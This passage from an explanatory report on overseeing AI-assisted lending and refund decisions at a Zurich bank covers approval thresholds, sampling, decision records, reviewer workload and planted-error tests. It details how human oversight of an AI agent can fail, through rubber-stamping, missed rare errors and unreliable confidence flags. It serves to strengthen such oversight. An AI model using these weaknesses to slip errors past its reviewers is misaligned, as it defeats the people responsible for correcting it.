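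| People monitor afterwards | Patterns, gradual changes and unequal treatment | Rare errors outside the sample; harm that nobody can undo |

#### Approving every action

Suppose the Zurich bank's agent for refunding overcharged customers takes 2,000 actions a day. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each would need more than 11 hours to approve them all. The reviewer would soon be approving actions without reading them, as many software developers already do when coding agents ask for permission.

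Individual approval works better for actions that are rare and serious, such as closing an account. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) puts loan approvals in its highest risk category and would leave the final decision to a loan officer or risk manager, who can also pause the AI. This is workable for a few dozen loans a day if the officer sees the evidence, but it would not be for every file the agent opens while preparing a recommendation.

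#### Approving only above a threshold

The bank could require approval for refunds above CHF 500. This would stop a mistaken refund of CHF 50,000. But if the agent misread the fee schedule and wrongly refunded CHF 40 to 5,000 customers, the bank would pay out CHF 200,000 without anyone's approval. If the bank also limited total refunds to CHF 10,000 a day, the agent would have to stop after 250 of them.

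A threshold can also depend on how certain the system is. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines a loan model that flags its uncertain predictions for a human lender. The lender may have information about the applicant that the model lacks, and approve a good application that the model would have rejected. But the lender can refuse someone whom the model would have accepted. If such refusals mainly affect a protected group, its members are worse off than they would be without the reviewer. The bank should therefore analyse both kinds of override.

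The model's certainty would have been a poor guide to whether the decision needed review in the Konstanz case. A model given an income of EUR 4,500 a year may refuse the loan with high confidence, so nobody would be alerted. The EDPS says more generally that automated systems often can't detect the limits of their own abilities, and firms should not assume that they will hand over difficult cases.

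#### Monitoring afterwards

People can review a sample of actions afterwards. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example, but a random sample can easily miss problems that affect few people. If 30 of the bank's 10,000 refusals concern applicants with foreign payslips, a 10% sample will contain about three of them. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, and closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

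Software can run some checks on every case instead of a sample, such as counting refunds and comparing refusal rates across applicants. A person with the authority to stop the agent can then investigate anything unusual.

Monitoring comes too late to protect the first people affected. That may be tolerable for a mistaken refund, which the bank can correct or write off, but not when the agent sends one customer's payslip to another, because the disclosure can't be undone. For actions like that, the bank should require approval beforehand or deny the agent access to the data. For small refunds, a daily limit and good monitoring will probably catch more errors than a person who approves 2,000 of them.

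## How can a firm show who was responsible for an AI-assisted decision?

A firm can show who was responsible only if it assigned the roles beforehand and recorded what each person saw and did at the time. No Swiss or EU rule prescribes a single form for these records. The Zurich bank can use one set of documents to answer FINMA, the data protection authorities and the bodies enforcing the AI Act, because they would all ask about the same loan.

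Assume that the bank advertises euro loans in Konstanz, that it built the credit model itself, and that the AI Act covers its loans to people in Germany, so that every set of rules applies. The model recommends refusing the Konstanz applicant, and a credit officer confirms the refusal.

### Which duties already apply

| Rules | On 6 December 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | What the bank can produce |
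|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss financial market law | Adequate governance and risk management for the model | Same | Inventory entry, list of roles, test reports, analysis of overrides |
| FADP | Accurate data, impact assessment, record of processing; notice and human review on request if the decision is automated | Same | Impact assessment, decision record, refusal letter |
| GDPR | Proof of compliance; an exception and an explanation if the decision is automated | Same, unless the EU changes it | The same documents, plus the exception relied on |
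| AI Act | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Competent overseers, logs, notice to the applicant, fundamental rights impact assessment, explanation; as provider, also design for oversight and quality management | Training records, role descriptions, logs |

If the bank's model qualifies for the exemption for older systems, the AI Act's later duties apply only once its design changes significantly.

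Article 5(2) of the GDPR comes closest to a general duty to keep proof, because it requires a firm to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles. The FADP has no equally explicit duty. Its Article 12 requires a record of processing activities, but this covers types of processing, not individual decisions. The credit model's record would not show who refused the Konstanz loan. It could be a single page giving the purpose, the categories of people and data, the recipients and, if possible, the retention period and security measures.

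The bank could still write one description of its lending process, including the risks to applicants and the safeguards, and use it for the Swiss and EU data protection assessments and later for the fundamental rights assessment. Homburger's *The New Swiss Laws* (2022), a law firm's edition of the FADP, cross-references the matching GDPR provisions. The FADP also lets a firm skip the Swiss impact assessment if it uses a suitably certified system, but this is less useful here because the GDPR has no such exemption.

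### Who decides what

Here is one way to allocate the roles. Some of the separations follow from law or supervisory expectations, and others are good practice.

| Role | Decides | Should not also be |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Which uses of AI the bank permits and how much risk it accepts | Part of the bank's management |
| Named owner (head of private lending) | Whether to use the model, with which cut-off score, and when to suspend it | Validator or auditor |
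| Model developer | Which data and method the model uses | Validator or auditor |
| Independent validator (in risk control) | Whether the tests support the intended use, and on what conditions | Developer, owner or auditor |
| Reviewer (credit officer) | Whether this applicant gets the loan | The person who hears her appeal |
| Data protection adviser | Nothing about the loan or the model; advises on both | Owner, or anyone else who decides how the bank uses customer data |
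| Internal audit | What to examine, and whether the other roles work as documented | Any of the above |

This follows the "three lines of defence", a common model in banking that the FSB applies to AI. The business unit assesses the results and risks of its own uses of AI, a separate risk function checks them and keeps an overview of the whole firm, and internal audit provides independent assurance. The FSB adds that the people who check must have enough skill and power to challenge the business effectively. A validator who reports to the head of private lending would not be independent and would have little power to challenge the business.

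The owner should come from lending, not IT. In its 2024 commentary, VISCHER advises that someone from the department that normally takes a decision should answer for the AI used in it from end to end. VISCHER also prefers individuals to committees. A committee can still discuss the model before launch, but the owner should sign the approval. If the owner wants to launch despite the validator's objection, the executive board should decide, and the file should contain both opinions.

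Under the FADP, private firms may choose whether to appoint a data protection adviser. The adviser needs to be independent, expert and free of incompatible tasks only if the firm wants to consult the adviser instead of the FDPIC about a high remaining risk. Under the GDPR, a firm's data protection officer, if it has one, must always be free of instructions and conflicts of interest. For a bank subject to both laws, the simplest course is to follow the stricter one.

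The AI Act may also require a representative outside the bank. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before making a high-risk system available on the EU market. Authorities can then turn to the representative as well as the provider. A model that runs only in Zurich may not count as "available" on that market, so the bank should get legal advice before December 2027.

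#### What a small bank can combine

A bank with 60 employees won't have seven people to spare for one model. At a symposium for small banks in September 2026, FINMA's director Stefan Walter rejected the complaint that the authority controls such banks too heavily. According to finews.ch's *Stefan Walter* (2026), he called proportionality the central principle of banking supervision and said FINMA supervises more intensively where risks are high.

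The small bank could use an outside lawyer as its data protection adviser and pay another firm to validate the model. Its head of lending could be both the owner and the person who hears appeals, as long as she had not confirmed the refusal herself. But the bank should not let the developer validate the model, because a wrong refusal harms the applicant as much as it would at a larger bank.

### The decision record

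The decision record covers one decision about one customer. The invented entries below show what the bank would have recorded under its existing procedure, in which the officer's screen displayed only a score.

| Field | Entry for the Konstanz loan | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2, cut-off score 600 | To rerun the case on the same model and find its test report |
| Inputs | Annual income EUR 4,500, read from payslip | To find wrong data and answer the applicant's request for it |
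| Output | Score 412, "refuse" | To separate the model's recommendation from the bank's decision |
| Reasons shown | None | To establish what the reviewer could have known |
| Reviewer | Officer's name and function | To know whom to ask, and whether she had the training and authority |
| Time spent | 41 seconds | To judge whether she could have read the file |
| Changes made | None, no comment | To analyse overrides and find weaknesses in the model |
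| Explanation given | Letter saying "insufficient income", with date and wording | To prove what the applicant learned, and when |

With these eight entries, the bank can work out most of what happened. The income figure was wrong before the officer opened the case, and she could not have noticed. The owner answers for approving a procedure in which officers confirm refusals without seeing the income. The validator's report on version 4.2 will show whether anyone tested how the system handles monthly and annual salaries. If nobody did, the validator has to explain why. The bank can also search for other applicants with an implausibly low annual income and correct their refusals before they complain.

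I think the bank should keep this record, even though a lawyer might advise recording less because an authority or court could use it against the bank. Without the record, the bank could not show that the officer had followed its procedure, or show FINMA that it monitors its model. It would also find it hard to argue that a person had really made the decision, which matters for the rules on automated decisions.

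#### Making the fields reliable

The bank should store the reasons shown on screen at the time. If it asks a language model months later why version 4.2 refused the loan, the answer will be plausible but won't be evidence of the reason. Where generative AI drafts the refusal letter, the record should also identify which version of the bank's instruction it used. The FSB suggests keeping these versions and the generative model's settings, so that a firm can trace changes in performance and return to an earlier configuration.

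A file may stay open for ten minutes while the officer is on the phone, so a long time in the time field proves little. A very short time is more informative, since an officer can't read a payslip and three bank statements in four seconds. These times are also personal data about the officer, so the bank should tell its staff why it collects them. It should also avoid ranking officers by speed, which would encourage them to make decisions without reading the file.

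"No changes" is the weakest entry because an officer who read everything and agreed leaves the same record as one who read nothing. The bank could fix this by having officers enter the monthly income from the payslip before they see the score. The software would multiply that figure by twelve and stop the case if the result did not match the model's input. This would give the bank evidence that a person had looked at the payslip. It would also have caught the error in the Konstanz applicant's case, where the payslip showed income equivalent to EUR 54,000 a year but the model's input was EUR 4,500.

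#### How long to keep it

The FADP requires the bank to destroy or anonymise personal data once it no longer needs them for their purpose, whereas the AI Act will require it to keep some records. From December 2027, the bank must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the bank is the provider, it must also keep the model's technical documentation for ten years after putting the system into service.

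The bank could keep the full decision record for as long as the applicant can realistically complain or sue, then anonymise it and use it only for statistics. It should keep the test reports for each version at least as long as the records that refer to that version, because knowing that version 4.2 produced a score is of little use if the bank has deleted its information about version 4.2.

### How much can one reviewer check?

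The following calculation is illustrative, and its figures do not come from any real bank.

A credit officer who has to review 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day, with no breaks, has 96 seconds for each. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, she receives six wrong ones a day. If she catches half of them, three wrong decisions reach customers every day, or 660 in a year of 220 working days.

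The bank's ordinary statistics would look excellent, because a named person reviewed all 300 files and 99% of the final decisions were right. But if reading a file properly takes six minutes, reading all 300 takes 30 hours of work a day, which requires almost four officers.

#### Finding the errors by sampling

FINMA mentions sampling as one way to check the quality of an application's outputs. Suppose a second officer re-examines 30 of the 300 files each day, without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. On average, her sample contains 0.3 wrong decisions, so on almost three days out of four she will find none. A manager who looked at one day's sample would probably conclude that there was no problem.

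After 20 working days, she has re-examined 600 files and found about six wrong decisions. That suggests an error rate of 1%, or three wrong decisions a day. With so few errors found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about one to six a day, and it will be higher if she misses some. Over the same period, the decision records will contain about 60 justified overrides by the first officer. If roughly 60 more errors got past the first officer, that officer is catching about half of all errors.

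At six minutes a file, this sampling takes three hours a day. If the bank samples risky groups more heavily to save time, it has to adjust for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

#### Finding them with planted errors

The bank could measure the officer's detection rate directly by planting errors. If it planted two a day for 20 days and she caught 20 of the 40, her true detection rate would probably be between 34% and 66%. That range is wide, but the bank could no longer assume that its reviewers catch nearly everything.

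The bank should then repeat the test with six minutes for each file. If she catches 34 of 40, the workload was the main problem, and the owner has to hire more officers or send fewer files to review. If she still catches only half, the bank should look at her screen and her training. Either way, it would be unfair to treat the three daily errors as hers alone, because the owner set the workload and approved the procedure.

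#### What an override rate near zero proves

In this example, an officer who catches half the errors changes 1% of the recommendations, and one who catches all of them changes 2%, if neither raises false alarms. Most managers would call both rates low, so the override rate alone doesn't distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

The number of overrides becomes informative once the bank has a separate estimate of how often the model is wrong. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and the officer catches half of those, the chance that she overrides nothing is about one in twenty for a day and less than one in a million for a week. A week without overrides would show that she is not catching half the errors, but not whether she lacks time, information or permission.

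If sampling showed instead that the model was wrong once in 10,000 cases, a month without overrides would be normal. The bank would then need other proof that its officers read the files, such as the income figures they type in. A high override rate doesn't prove good review either. The FSB would also have firms investigate when people override an AI agent so often that something more basic seems to be wrong.

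### What a low-risk use needs

Most AI uses don't justify this much effort. VISCHER lists recording and evaluating meetings among the uses it sees at financial institutions. If the lending team has an AI tool summarise its weekly meeting and the summary gives the wrong date for a new application form, somebody will notice and correct it, and no customer will be worse off.

For this tool, the bank could reasonably make do with:

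- one inventory entry with a low risk class and a named owner
- a short rule that whoever called the meeting checks names, dates, figures and decisions before sending the summary
- basic training on typical errors, which also supports AI literacy
- the consent of everyone present, since secretly recording a private conversation can be an offence in Switzerland

It would not need a separate validator, a record of each summary, a time log or planted errors, because it is neither a material application in FINMA's sense nor a high-risk system under the AI Act.

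In its report on 2025, FINMA says its own staff use AI assistants for time-consuming tasks such as summarising public documents. It also uses AI to analyse large volumes of text where the data's classification permits. A bank could draw a similar distinction by letting staff summarise published reports freely but restricting customer files to a few approved tools. FINMA also uses AI to help sort cases of suspected insider trading. This can affect the people under suspicion, so it needs much closer checks than a summary of a published report.

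A change in how a bank uses a tool can move it into a higher class, even if the software stays the same. If the bank's credit committee uses the meeting tool and the summary becomes the only record of why it refused a CHF 2 million loan, a missing objection or a wrong amount would distort the bank's evidence. The committee's chair should then check the minutes against the recording or her notes before signing the minutes. After that, the bank can usually delete the recording.

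### What firms say they do

Firms disclose little about how they document individual decisions. Much of the available information comes from supervisors, who usually don't name the firms.

The FSB's consultation report gives the most detailed account. Some large international banks keep a central AI inventory in dedicated software, which records each use's purpose, scope, risk rating, dependencies, responsible staff and approvals. The software may also track open issues, show which models depend on each other, and set checkpoints at important stages. Some banks that use less AI keep their records in spreadsheets, which is sensible because complete, current entries matter more than the software used.

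The FSB mentions approvals in its account of inventories but not who grants them, so the account is weak evidence on whether committees or individuals decide. Outsiders also cannot check whether the entries are complete, because the banks are anonymous. FINMA found in its supervision that many firms struggled with completeness.

The FSB reports that some institutions limit staff to specified generative AI tools on prescribed platforms. This controls where data goes but does not ensure that anyone checks the text, so firms also need rules on checking it and on telling customers about AI use. VISCHER reads FINMA's 2023 expectations to mean that a bank need not mention AI that helps an adviser polish an email, but should make clear when a chatbot answers a customer without human involvement.

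In FINMA's survey of early 2025, about half of the institutions had defined an explicit AI strategy. They saw the greatest risks in data quality, data protection and results that nobody could adequately explain. The survey relies on the firms' own answers, and having a strategy does not show who approved a particular model.

Danske Bank is a rare named example. In *Joukkuepeliä rikollisuutta vastaan* (2026), an article by the Finnish financial industry's trade association, Finanssiala, the bank's fraud prevention manager, Riku-Pekka Huhanantti, says that AI is not the sole decision-maker and that a person has the main role in the process. This is a reasonable policy for fraud prevention, where a false alarm can block an honest customer's payment. But the statement is unaudited, and to support it the bank would have to publish how many alerts each employee handles, how often employees disagree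 with the system, and how many planted or sampled errors they find.
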